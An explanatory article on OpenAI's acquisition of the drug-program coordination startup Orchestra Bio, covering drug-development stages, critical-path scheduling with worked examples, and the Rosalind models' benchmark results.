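# OpenAI's purchase of Orchestra Bio and the AI labs' move into managing drug development

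## How a medicine is developed and who coordinates the work

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had bought Orchestra Bio, a startup whose AI agents help drug companies plan and track drug programs (Mills, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, 2026). OpenAI's rival Anthropic had bought another startup, Coefficient Bio, in April. The Orchestra Bio purchase raises the question of how far the two companies have moved from supplying research models to managing drug development.

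An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A drug program is all the work on one potential medicine, from the first biological idea to approval. Much of that work is scheduling studies, negotiating contracts, writing documents and waiting for other people's results, rather than research in the ordinary sense. How much of this an agent could usefully take over depends on how the tasks are connected.

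### One program, from target to approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. Its *Drug Approval* explains the process through the invented example of a small company, Green Pharmaceuticals, and its drug for type 2 diabetes, lowagliflozin.

A program starts with a target, the molecule in the body that the medicine should act on. For lowagliflozin this is SGLT2, a protein in the kidneys that returns glucose to the blood before it can leave in the urine. Biologists in universities and companies choose targets based on genetic studies, experiments on diseased tissue and published papers. They pass on an argument that the protein matters in the disease and that interfering with it would help.

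Chemists, or protein engineers if the medicine is to be an antibody, then make molecules that act on the target. They test the molecules, alter the best ones and test again until one is good enough to become the candidate, the molecule or therapy that the company will develop. *Business Risk Mitigation in the Development Process*, a review of cancer drug development, puts discovery research at 4.5 years.

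The candidate next goes to toxicologists for preclinical studies, which are done in cells, in animals or on a computer before any test in people. Many of these toxicologists work at a contract research organization, an outside company that runs studies for drug developers. For lowagliflozin, the FDA lists as a minimum evidence that the drug has its intended effect; checks on the nervous system, heart, liver, kidneys and breathing; measurements of how the body absorbs and clears the drug; short toxicity studies in two animal species; and a laboratory test for damage to genes. The cancer review gives this stage one year. Some animal work continues long after that, because animal studies have to match the dose and duration of the human trials they support.

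Meanwhile, process chemists, at the company or at a contract manufacturer, have to make the molecule in larger amounts and to a consistent purity. Before the first trial, they must describe the active ingredient and how they make it, show that it is stable, and compare the impurities in the batches given to animals with those in the batches meant for people. The manufacturing and animal-study teams therefore have to coordinate. If the manufacturer changes a step and a new impurity appears, the completed animal studies may no longer cover the material that volunteers will take.

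All of this goes into the investigational new drug application, which a developer files with the US regulator, the FDA, before testing a drug in people. The company's regulatory staff, or a consultant at Green Pharmaceuticals, assemble it from the animal data, the manufacturing information, the plan for the first trial and the trial doctors' qualifications. The company must then wait 30 calendar days before starting the trial. If FDA reviewers find the trial unsafe, they impose a clinical hold. Once the company has answered their objections, the reviewers have another 30 days to decide. An institutional review board, a panel of scientists and non-scientists that oversees research on people, separately reviews the trial plan and the consent form.

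Trials come in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, usually in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, and takes 1.5 years according to the cancer review. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works and at what dose, typically in a few hundred patients, and takes about 2.5 years. By these figures, Phase 2 starts about seven years after the program began, and for a new target it is the first serious test of the biologists' original argument. Phase 3 takes another 2.5 years and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. Doctors at hospitals and clinics treat the participants, while the company or a contract research organization supplies the drug, checks the records and analyzes the results.

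*Trained Immunity*, a guide to drug discovery, describes two requirements for a program to advance. The company needs evidence of a clinical effect in patients, usually partway through Phase 2, and then a dose that regulators accept before it commits to Phase 3. The FDA strongly encourages a meeting at that point. The company sends its Phase 3 plans and summaries of the earlier trials about a month ahead, and the FDA may cancel the meeting if they do not arrive. Throughout the trials, the company has 7 days to report a suspected fatal or life-threatening reaction and 15 days to report other serious and unexpected ones.

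The last filing is the new drug application, which contains everything from the animal studies to the Phase 3 results, along with the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete. If it isn't, the company must fix it and resubmit the whole application. A standard review of a new type of drug ends 10 months after the 60-day period, or 12 months after submission. A priority review ends 8 months after submission. The cancer review allows 18 months from submission to launch.

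### Time, cost and failure

Those stage lengths add up to 13.5 years, which is within the range of roughly 10 to 15 years that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) gives for the average time from target discovery to US approval. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers nine US startups that each brought a biologic (a medicine made with living cells) to approval on their own, and reports a median of 13.5 years from first financing to approval and 7.9 years from the start of Phase 1. The sample is very small, and 7.9 years is probably on the short side for trials and review because all nine companies succeeded and most had skipped Phase 1 or merged it with another phase.

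Estimates of cost vary more. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) examined 268 developers and estimated a median cost of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion for each drug newly approved in 2019. Both figures include spending on abandoned drugs and the cost of tying up capital for years. Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* puts the average cost from discovery to launch at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion a year earlier. Deloitte follows large companies, but size alone does not explain the gap, since Mulcahy and colleagues found that the 20 most active firms spent about 27% less than the others for each month a patient was in a trial. Claims that AI will cut the cost of a drug therefore need to specify which measure of cost they use.

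Most drugs that enter trials fail. The standard measure is the likelihood of approval, which is the product of the success rates in Phase 1, Phase 2, Phase 3 and regulatory review. It was 9.6% for 7,455 programs between 2006 and 2015, according to an industry analysis summarized in *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*. Phase 2 had the lowest success rate, with only 30.7% of candidates going on to Phase 3. Raising that rate to 40% while the others stayed the same would lift the likelihood of approval to about 12.5%.

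Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled 60 published failure rates, with data through 2017, and found a mean of about 91% for the 2010s, roughly the same as in the 1960s. Several of them belong to organizations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, so they have a stake in showing that animal studies predict poorly, but their overall rate agrees with the industry's count. They attribute 77% of failures to biology, meaning that the drug did not work well enough, was unsafe, or was not processed by the body as needed.

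Operational problems, the category most relevant to coordination software, accounted for 5% of failures in Phases 2 and 3 in an analysis that the cancer review cites. Lack of efficacy accounted for 56% and safety for 28%. Better management can hardly rescue a drug that does not work. It can mostly change how long development takes, and it may bring an ineffective drug to its failed trial sooner and at less expense. That has some value, since roughly three quarters of research spending goes on failures, by the estimates Filipova and colleagues cite.

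### The program manager and the critical path

Green Pharmaceuticals has only one conference room, so like most small developers it would have to hire animal facilities, factories and trial sites. Large companies also contract out much of this work when they lack the capacity or expertise. Within a company, chemistry, toxicology, manufacturing, clinical and regulatory staff work in separate departments, while regulators and review boards are legally independent of the company. Each party keeps its own records. When OpenAI announced the Orchestra purchase, it described teams that run programs across internal departments and external partners, often on disconnected systems.

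The program manager coordinates this work. In the FDA's story, the nearest equivalent is Jon Soto, an operations manager who knows little about drugs but a lot about processes. The regulatory consultant draws a long line on the whiteboard, and Soto adds milestones to it as she talks. In a real program, the manager keeps a plan like this current for years. Managers collect progress reports from every department and contractor, track which tasks depend on others, warn when a date is about to slip, and set out options for the program's leader. They do not normally choose the dose or judge whether the drug is safe.

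The most important part of the plan is the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that sets the earliest date a program can finish. Suppose a company has just chosen its candidate (the durations are invented). It needs three months to make a batch for the animal studies and six months to run and report them, so the safety data are ready in month 9. Meanwhile, the manufacturer needs eight months to make the batch for people and two more to test its stability, so those results are ready in month 10. Once both sets of results are in, writing the investigational new drug application takes a month and the FDA's waiting period takes another, so the trial can begin in month 12.

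Manufacturing is on the critical path in this plan, while the animal studies have a month to spare. If the studies finish two weeks early or two weeks late, the trial still starts in month 12. If they run two months late, they become the critical path and the trial moves to month 13. Halving the time it takes to write the application would save two weeks whether manufacturing or the animal studies finish last, because the application comes after both, but the company cannot shorten the 30-day wait.

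A tool that speeds up one task may therefore save months or nothing at all, depending on where the task sits in the program, and its effect can change as the program proceeds. The gaps between trials took up 17 months of a typical program's development time in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*. They grew by three months in 2025, according to the institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). The institute's parent company sells clinical research services and has an interest in showing that trials could run faster. Companies also use the gaps to analyze data, meet regulators, make more of the drug and sometimes look for money. Still, better coordination is most likely to save time by removing some of those months. The institute regards patient enrollment as the largest opportunity to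 shorten the trials themselves.

### Three kinds of AI help

The most established use of AI is designing molecules. In *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, Roland (2026) reviewed programs at small companies with verified AI involvement. Most had used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target, and fewer had used it to find the target. In this small group, the Phase 1 success rate was 75%, well above that of comparable programs without AI, but the Phase 2 rate was no better. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes the same pattern in an earlier group and reports one explanation, that most AI-derived programs work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. A safe molecule still fails in Phase 2 if it is aimed at the wrong target. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model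 for life sciences research*, no drug designed entirely by AI had made it through Phase 3 when OpenAI released its life sciences model GPT-Rosalind in April 2026.

A second use is analyzing evidence. A model reads papers, searches databases, interprets experimental results and proposes the next experiment. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind largely for this work and aimed it at the early stages of discovery, but similar reading and writing continues up to the final application for approval. The model produces an answer or a document, which a scientist can check against its sources.

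Coordinating work requires different information. The software needs records showing that the animal batch left the factory on Tuesday, that the toxicology report depends on it, and that the regulatory team has promised a filing date based on both. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio to Develop AI Tools for Drug Programs* (2026), Orchestra's software shows how a change in one part of a program may affect the rest, and its agents gather information and possible responses for the people in charge, who still make the decisions. With the new impurity, such an agent would ideally detect the manufacturer's change, find the animal study it calls into question, and work out how repeating the study would affect the filing date. This requires no new biology, but it does require up-to-date records from several organizations, and a missing record could make the agent's forecast wrong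 without anyone noticing.

None of these uses has yet made the industry as a whole faster. Roland notes that development times lengthened in 2025, matching the longest of the past decade. Deloitte judged in *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* that AI had not yet reduced research costs or sped up development across the industry, and had probably added to the cost of each drug. It advised companies to build AI into their entire operations instead of isolated pockets. Deloitte sells that kind of advice, but the critical path gives some reason to think the advice is right.

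## What OpenAI bought with Orchestra Bio

Orchestra Bio started in San Francisco in 2022 and stayed out of public view until August 2025, when it had fewer than twenty employees, according to 衡宇 (2026) in *OpenAI抢滩AI制药*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Company profiles differ slightly. Built In's *Orchestra* lists 2021 as the founding year and 17 employees, while *Orchestra Bio*, a page on the job site Simplify, lists 2022 and 20 employees by July 2026. Orchestra BioMed, a Nasdaq-listed maker of medical devices, is a separate company, as AiSeek noted in *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million* (2026).

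Orchestra's chief executive, Ashoka Rajendra, and its chief technology officer, Andy Xu, both came from software companies. Rajendra had managed products for research and manufacturing at Benchling, which makes software that biotech scientists use to record experiments and samples. Xu had spent almost 19 years at Microsoft.

Orchestra Bio's job advertisement *Senior Fullstack Engineer*, from soon after the public launch, lists $20 million in funding from 8VC, Andreessen Horowitz, Insight Partners, Definition and Haystack. Simplify also mentions debt financing in 2026 but gives no amount, so the total may be somewhat higher.

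It is harder to tell how many drug companies used the product. In the advertisement, Orchestra said its customers worked on neurodegeneration, cancer, metabolic disease and biomanufacturing, but named none of them. Simplify, citing the site VentureCapitalTracker, mentions pilots and dozens of biotech "design partners" before the general release. Design partners try an early version and advise on it, often at little or no cost, so this doesn't show how many companies ran real programs on Orchestra. A Luma listing for a biotech event names Rajendra as a presenter alongside managers from Accent Therapeutics, Nimbus Therapeutics and Pheon Therapeutics, but it doesn't show that those companies were customers.

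### The sale

OpenAI said in its October 20 announcement that it would bring Orchestra's team and technology into Rosalind, its brand for life sciences models and tools. It did not disclose the price or, according to EconoTimes, a release date for the combined tools. Mills reports that OpenAI hopes AI can shorten drug development, but neither Mills nor EconoTimes estimates how much time Orchestra's software would save.

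Orchestra had about 20 employees and its product had been public for 14 months, so OpenAI probably gained an experienced team and an early design more than an established business. Simplify says Orchestra's weak points as a startup were that drug companies and their contractors are slow to buy software and that 20 people could not serve every part of that market. OpenAI already works with large drug companies, including Moderna and Novo Nordisk, so it can offer the software to customers that Orchestra might have needed years to win.

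### How the software works

Most public information about the product comes from Orchestra itself or from directories that seem to repeat its descriptions. API Evangelist, a site that rates how openly companies document their software, profiled the company in *Orchestra Bio* in September 2026. It found a marketing site, a blog and a web application, but no public documentation and no public interface for developers. Outsiders therefore had no technical documentation explaining how the product stored a program or how its agents reached their conclusions.

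A customer first brings its program data together. Simplify lists research plans, finances, hiring and experiment tracking, and hotfix.jobs' *Orchestra Bio* adds the dependencies between pieces of work. Orchestra also wanted to use language models on "unstructured data", information that isn't stored in fixed fields. In a drug program this would presumably include emails, meeting notes and contractors' progress reports, which often mention a problem before anyone enters it in a schedule.

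The software then has to represent the program as connected tasks. Orchestra's internal format is not public, but any scheduling system of this kind needs a record for each task with an owner, an expected duration, a current status and a list of the tasks that must finish first. The software can use these links between tasks to calculate dates. API Evangelist's *Orchestra*, a second profile of the company, describes central roadmaps shared by company leaders, program teams and scientific groups. A toxicologist looking up a single study and an executive looking up the filing date would be working from the same records.

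Customers can have agents monitor studies, track timelines and identify possible delays, according to Mills. 衡宇 adds that the agents analyze which tasks depend on which and predict the knock-on effects of a delay. An agent has to interpret language to decide from a contractor's email that a batch will be late, and it can get this wrong. Calculating the effect on the filing date is then arithmetic, and the answer will be correct if the task durations and dependencies are correct.

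The software is supposed to help compare responses when a delay threatens the plan. Orchestra advertised for engineers to build tools for modeling different routes to market and the trade-offs between time, money and technical risk. Language models would help generate and evaluate these scenarios. The advertisement is good evidence of what Orchestra planned to build, but weaker evidence that the feature was finished or worked well.

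EconoTimes reports that people still choose between the options, but the limits on the agents are less clear. API Evangelist describes the product as automating research workflows but doesn't specify which actions an agent can take by itself. Sending a contractor a reminder without approval carries little risk, but a company could lose its place at the testing facility if an agent moved a booked study without asking.

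### What it would replace

The scheduling calculation dates from the late 1950s, when DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical path method. Microsoft Project has long been able to run it on an ordinary office computer. A typical small drug company might keep its timeline in Microsoft Project or Smartsheet, its budget in a spreadsheet, its experiments in Benchling and its agreements with contractors in email. Before each leadership meeting, the program manager asks everyone for updates, revises the timeline and copies the result into slides.

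Orchestra's software would mainly replace this collecting and copying. Microsoft Project can show within seconds how a late batch affects the schedule, but only after someone has learned about the delay and typed it in. It usually won't show the effect on the budget, which is in another file. If Orchestra's agents can keep the timeline and the budget current automatically, they would improve on the older tools, even though the calculation is the same.

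The company would probably still keep its official study data and manufacturing records elsewhere, since regulators may inspect them and the quality department must control changes to them. Orchestra would then be a layer on top of these systems. Simplify names Microsoft, Benchling and Smartsheet as competitors that could add such a layer to products their customers already use. This threat may have been one reason that Orchestra, a small company, sold.

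Descriptions of Orchestra also differ on how far it extends beyond the customer's company. Simplify presents it chiefly as a way for biotech companies to share data and manage joint projects with contract research organizations and contract manufacturers. hotfix.jobs describes it as a tool for planning and running a biotech's own research. If a manufacturer updates its tasks directly in the system, an agent can detect a delay as soon as it is recorded, but if the manufacturer only sends a monthly email, the agent may have no more information than the program manager who receives it.

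### A worked example

Suppose a company has chosen its drug candidate and is preparing its investigational new drug application (the figures here are invented). It needs five months to make a batch of the drug, then six months to run a safety study in animals with that batch. Meanwhile, another team spends four months on the formulation, the mixture of drug and other ingredients that patients will take, then three months testing whether it stays stable in storage. Once both the safety study and the stability tests are done, the company needs two months to write and submit the application.

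The software first works forward through the network. A task can start when the last of the tasks it depends on has finished:

earliest start = the latest of the earliest finishes of the tasks it depends on

earliest finish = earliest start + duration

The filing depends on the safety study, which finishes in month 11 (5 + 6), and the stability tests, which finish in month 7 (4 + 3), so work on the filing starts in month 11 and ends in month 13.

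It then works backward from month 13 to find how late each task could finish without delaying the filing. A task's slack is the difference between its latest and earliest possible finish.

| Task | Duration (months) | Depends on | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the batch | 5 | None | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety study | 6 | Batch | 5 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
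| Formulation | 4 | None | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Stability tests | 3 | Formulation | 4 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| Filing | 2 | Safety study, stability tests | 11 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

If the batch takes two months longer, it is ready in month 7, the safety study ends in month 13 and the company files in month 15. If the formulation takes two months longer instead, the stability tests end in month 9, but the company still files in month 13 as planned because the filing cannot start until the safety study ends in month 11.

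The formulation and the stability tests share four months of slack, so a two-month delay in the formulation leaves only two months of slack for the stability tests. A five-month delay would push the end of the stability tests to month 12, put both tasks on the critical path and move the filing to month 14.

Task durations are uncertain, so a plan with a single date for each task tends to look safer than it is. Suppose the safety study has an 80% chance of finishing by month 11 and the stability tests have a 95% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both are ready is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. With five independent chains of tasks, each with a 90% chance of being on time, the chance that all five finish on time is about 59%. A manager who hears from five departments that each is probably on schedule could easily be too confident about the filing date.

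### Where an agent could help

The clearest benefit would be learning about problems early. For example, the manufacturer might mention in month 2, near the end of a long email, that a raw material will arrive two months late, when the animal facility has already reserved space for the safety study from month 5. If the company notices in month 2, it can move the reservation to month 7 and file in month 15. If it notices only when the batch fails to arrive in month 5, the facility may have no free space until month 9, and the company would file in month 17. An agent that found the sentence in the email would save two months, although it could do nothing about the late material.

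An agent could also work out the alternatives. Say the company spends $1.5 million a month to keep the program going, so waiting two months costs $3 million. The facility offers to finish the study a month faster for $600,000. The chemists also have an older batch, just large enough for the study, so the study could start on time. But if the new batch contains different impurities, the company will have to repeat the study for $2 million, starting in month 7, and file in month 15 after all. The chemists put the chance of this at 30%.

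| Response | Filing complete | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the new batch | Month 15 | $3.0 million |
| Pay for a faster study | Month 14 | $2.1 million |
| Use the older batch | Month 13, or month 15 if the study has to be repeated | $1.5 million |

The last figure is the chemists' 30% estimate of the chance of different impurities, multiplied by the $5 million cost of a second study and two months of delay. Using the older batch looks best at 30%, but paying for a faster study has the lower expected cost if the chance is above 42%. An agent can do this calculation and report how sensitive the result is to the estimate, but it would need the chemists, or very good data on similar molecules, to know whether 30% is reasonable.

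The comparison also leaves out that repeating the study would use a second group of animals, and that a company with little cash might not be able to afford the worst case even if the average looks good. Program leaders have to weigh these considerations, which is a good reason to leave the choice to them.

Sometimes the useful advice would be to leave a delay alone. When the formulation slips by two months, the team responsible may ask for money to catch up. The network shows that catching up would not make the filing any earlier, so the company could spend the money on the batch or the safety study instead.

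### Where wrong data would mislead it

That advice about the formulation depends on the links in the network being right. Suppose the animals have to receive the drug in its new formulation, but nobody has recorded that the safety study depends on it. The formulation will be ready in month 4 and the study is due to start in month 5, so the formulation's true slack is one month. If the formulation is delayed by two months, it is ready in month 6, the study ends in month 12 and the company files in month 14. The software would still show a filing in month 13 and advise against spending money on the formulation, even though the money is now needed there.

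This error is hard to catch because the durations are accurate, the statuses are current and the arithmetic is correct. A toxicologist would probably notice the missing link at once, but only if someone showed them the plan. Program managers often discover such links in conversation, so a company that held fewer meetings because an agent was tracking the schedule could lose one way of finding them.

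An agent can also misread text. A manufacturer might write that it has "released the batch for testing", meaning that its quality department has only begun to check it. If an agent misreads this as saying that the batch is ready to ship, it will mark the task as complete and show the safety study starting weeks too early. The software would then carry the wrong date into the filing, the budget and the plan for the first trial. In an ordinary spreadsheet, the mistake might stay in one file until somebody copied it.

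False alarms are a problem too, because managers will start to ignore an agent that reports a delay every time a scientist writes that an experiment is "taking forever". A sensible design would show the sentence behind each change and ask the task's owner to confirm any change that moves the filing date. In the example, owners would only have to answer questions about tasks on or near the critical path, which would limit interruptions. Orchestra's software has no public documentation, so it is unclear how much of this it does.

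### Joining Orchestra to Rosalind

OpenAI wants the combined product to help scientists make discoveries and also manage the work of turning them into treatments. The existing Rosalind products mostly help with discovery. In 衡宇's account, the GPT-Rosalind model reasons about scientific questions, Rosalind Workbench connects scientific tools and data, and Orchestra would organize the program. Mills reports that OpenAI and Orchestra want agents to connect scientific findings with the decisions and next steps that follow.

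The example suggests how that might work, although the finished product may differ. Suppose early blood tests in month 8, halfway through the safety study, show signs of liver stress at the highest dose. A research model could look for similar results with related drugs and suggest a two-month experiment to find the cause. The coordination software could calculate that an experiment started immediately would end in month 10 without delaying the filing. Waiting for the full study to end in month 11 before starting it would delay the filing to month 15.

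This advice would require both the research model, to propose the experiment, and the scheduling software, to supply the filing date. The combined system would also need an accurate record from the manufacturer or the animal facility to check whether enough of the batch was left for the extra experiment. The scientists would still have to judge whether the liver signal was serious enough to stop the study, regardless of the schedule.

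## The Rosalind models and tools that Orchestra joins

The existing Rosalind products help scientists answer research questions but do not track a drug program's schedule. OpenAI offers the GPT-Rosalind model through a workspace called Rosalind Workbench. Plugins connect the model to scientific databases and analysis software.

### The model, the workspace and the plugins

GPT-Rosalind is a general OpenAI model with extra training in the life sciences. OpenAI built the June 2026 version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, from GPT-5.5, its flagship model at the time, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). The two are about equally capable outside biology. OpenAI also trained GPT-Rosalind to answer advanced biology questions that GPT-5.5 might refuse, but not malicious requests for help making a biological weapon. OpenAI therefore offers the model only through trusted access, to organizations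 that pass a review of their purpose and safeguards. For some drug companies, fewer refusals may matter as much as the extra training, because legitimate work on viruses or toxins can look like misuse.

Rosalind Workbench brings together a scientific question, specialized tools and evidence for a researcher to inspect, according to BioTender's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光* (2026). One of OpenAI's examples shows the cancer drug bortezomib attached to the proteasome, the protein complex it blocks.

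Researchers can also use GPT-Rosalind in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and running code. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) describes Codex viewers for DNA and protein sequences, alignments (related sequences lined up for comparison) and three-dimensional structures. Scientists can ask follow-up questions about whatever is open in the viewer.

There are two plugins for Codex. The Life Sciences Research plugin reaches more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools, and has ready-made routines for common jobs like looking up a protein structure or reviewing papers. The Life Sciences NGS Analysis plugin works with data from next-generation sequencing, which reads huge numbers of DNA or RNA fragments at once. For example, given data on gene activity in single cells, it chooses thresholds for filtering out poor-quality cells, records the filtering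 and reports if a program it needs is missing.

Anyone who uses Codex can run both plugins with OpenAI's general models, so the benefit to an organization of paying for access to GPT-Rosalind depends on how much better that model is than the general ones.

### From tumor DNA to follow-up options

OpenAI's June demonstration shows how the parts work together. In it, a scientist studying liquid biopsies, which are blood samples containing DNA fragments shed by tumors, wants to find mutations that could inform treatment.

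The scientist first gives the NGS Analysis plugin processed DNA records. The plugin turns them into an interactive notebook with charts of the cancer types and the most frequently altered genes. It also picks out mutations that recur across samples, mutations present in only a small share of the DNA, and changes between samples over time. These results lead the scientist to KRAS G12C.

KRAS is a protein that helps control cell growth. In the G12C mutation, the amino acid cysteine replaces glycine at position 12, which tends to leave the protein switched on. Several approved cancer drugs work by attaching to this cysteine.

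Next, the Research plugin collects sourced information about KRAS as a target, the drugs that inhibit it and the ways tumors become resistant to them. The scientist uses the viewers to look at position 12, compare it with the same position in related proteins, and examine the pocket where an inhibitor binds. GPT-Rosalind then uses the evidence to propose options for follow-up work, and an expert can review each step.

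The demonstration illustrates the workflow well but is weak evidence that the tools can make discoveries. KRAS G12C is among the best-studied mutations in cancer, and someone had already processed the sequencing data. Cases are harder when the databases disagree or have little on the target. The demonstration also ends before the point at which a program manager would find a laboratory for the follow-up experiment and fit it into the schedule.

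### Releases and prices

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind on April 16, 2026 as a research preview for approved business customers in the United States. On June 3 it updated the model and opened applications to organizations in other countries. The preview ended on September 11, when the model became generally available to eligible organizations worldwide. Published prices took effect on October 5.

OpenAI priced the model, listed as gpt-rosalind-research, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) A second model with the same prices, gpt-rosalind-discovery, had appeared on the list by October 10. BioTender found no announcement explaining how the two differ, so the idea that the second specializes in drug discovery is a guess based on its name.

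Laboratories at US universities can apply separately through the Rosalind Academic Plan, as OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains. The head of the laboratory applies, and approval covers only that laboratory.

OpenAI followed with a newer model within weeks, publishing the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on October 30, ten days after it announced the Orchestra purchase. It lists gpt-6-rosalind at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, three times the price of the earlier model. OpenAI charges business users of ChatGPT $10 and $50 for the general model GPT-6 Astra, and gives them promotional pricing for GPT-6 Rosalind Research until at least the end of 2026.

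These prices are small next to the cost of drug development. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 wrote an average of 34,439 output tokens per task in one of OpenAI's tests, which would cost about $0.86 at the October price. The same number of tokens would cost about $2.58 with the newer model. Long projects with many attempts would cost more, but checking the answers would probably still be the larger expense.

### How much better than the general model?

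OpenAI designed three of the main tests with help from industry experts. Each compares GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5, the model it came from.

| Test | Work tested | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Gain in percentage points | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% | 2.4 | −7.2% |
| GeneBench | Analysis of genetic and other biological data | 21.6% | 20.4% | 1.2 | −31% |
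| LabWorkBench | Predicting and fixing laboratory results | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 | −5.3% |

MedChemBench covers the choices chemists make when they turn a molecule into a drug. The model has to read chemical structures, predict potency and toxicity, predict how the body will absorb and clear a compound, and plan how to make it. Some tasks require balancing several properties, since making a molecule more potent may also make it more toxic. OpenAI published the benchmark separately on November 20 in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*. In the June results, GPT-Rosalind failed nearly three quarters of the tasks on its first attempt.

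In GeneBench, an agent gets a synthetic dataset and has to plan the analysis, find and correct for flaws in the data, and calculate an answer. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, explains that GeneBench's designers built and checked the problems so that only one analysis leads to the right number. This makes grading reliable, although real datasets often allow several defensible analyses. The gain of 1.2 points is about one extra success in 83 attempts, and OpenAI gives no margin of error.

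The largest gain was on LabWorkBench, in which the model must link a change in a real laboratory protocol to its effect on the experiment. OpenAI used proprietary data, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In two other laboratory tests from the system card, GPT-Rosalind scored 53.3% against 44.1% on questions about unpublished procedures that scientists had used themselves, but 36.4% against 37.3% on questions about errors in commonly published protocols. The extra training seems to have helped most with practical knowledge that rarely appears in papers, but two tests are weak evidence for this.

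OpenAI's product page presents the same results as gains in performance per token: 53.7% for GeneBench, 18.0% for MedChemBench and 19.6% for LabWorkBench. The GeneBench figure comes from multiplying the ratio of the scores by the ratio of the output lengths:

(21.6 ÷ 20.4) × (24,270 ÷ 16,721) = 1.059 × 1.451 = 1.537

Nearly all of the 53.7% therefore comes from shorter output. That can lower a customer's bill, but the analysis is only slightly more likely to be correct.

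General models have also improved since June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 24, reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by GPT-6 models bound to five targets. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, and compared two general models on it. A drug company deciding whether to pay for GPT-Rosalind should compare it with the newest general model, because one release could erase a lead of a few points over GPT-5.5.

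### The Dyno Therapeutics comparison

Only one of these comparisons, from the April release, was with human experts. Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to design gene therapies, and OpenAI tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences. In one task the model predicted how well sequences would perform a function, and in the other it generated new sequences. Dyno had 57 earlier scores from people who work on AI and biology.

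OpenAI compared the best of the model's ten submissions with the human scores. It ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th percentile for generation.

Choosing the best of ten submissions makes these rankings hard to interpret. If the model's submissions had been no better than ten random draws from the human scores, the best would have landed at about the 91st percentile on average (10 ÷ 11) and passed the 95th about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The prediction result is therefore compatible with a model whose typical attempt was as good as a typical expert's. The generation result is a little below the 91st-percentile average expected from random human scores.

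The model may have been better than this suggests, because if its ten submissions were all very similar, any one of them would have ranked almost as high as the best. OpenAI's announcement gives only the best result and doesn't report how many attempts the human experts had, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

Best-of-ten is a reasonable measure for generation, because a laboratory can make ten designed sequences, test them all and keep the best. It is less suitable for prediction, because a scientist with ten conflicting predictions would not know which to trust until the experiment was over.

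April's other tests used public benchmarks. GPT-Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks in LABBench2, which includes searching the literature and designing laboratory protocols. GPT-Rosalind also had the best published score on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, but Liu and colleagues describe that benchmark as mostly saturated, meaning leading models already do well on it.

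### LifeSciBench and its operations tasks

LifeSciBench is the broadest of OpenAI's tests and comes closest to the work of running a program. OpenAI built it with Tacit Labs, and 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience wrote its 750 tasks. Each task has a list of things a good answer should contain, averaging 25 items, and each item is worth points. A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points.

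GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 25.7%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6% and xAI's Grok 4.3 13.0%. Liu and colleagues did not test any Anthropic models. There were 171 tasks that no model passed even once.

GPT-5.5 graded the answers using the experts' lists, Joy Jiao of OpenAI told R&D World. A model may favor answers written in its own style, which could help both OpenAI models against Gemini and Grok. Jiao said OpenAI would put parts of LifeSciBench, MedChemBench and GeneBench on independent leaderboards, which would make comparisons with other companies' models more convincing.

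The size of the gain over GPT-5.5 is also uncertain. Two weeks before these results, the system card listed LifeSciBench scores of 63.4% for GPT-Rosalind and 58.8% for GPT-5.5, a gap of 4.6 points compared with 10.4 in the later results. The card labels its scores as first-attempt pass rates, but they are closer to the later average scores with partial credit, 57.6% and 51.9%. OpenAI may have changed the scoring or the tasks between the two sets of results.

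OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind passed 57.7% of the tasks on translation, which involve connecting laboratory evidence to patients and trials. It passed 45.1% of tasks that contained only text, but 28.1% of those that required attached files or web pages. It passed 14.8% of tasks with a numerical answer. These weaknesses matter for program management, where the evidence is spread over spreadsheets, contracts and reports, and the answer is often a date or a cost.

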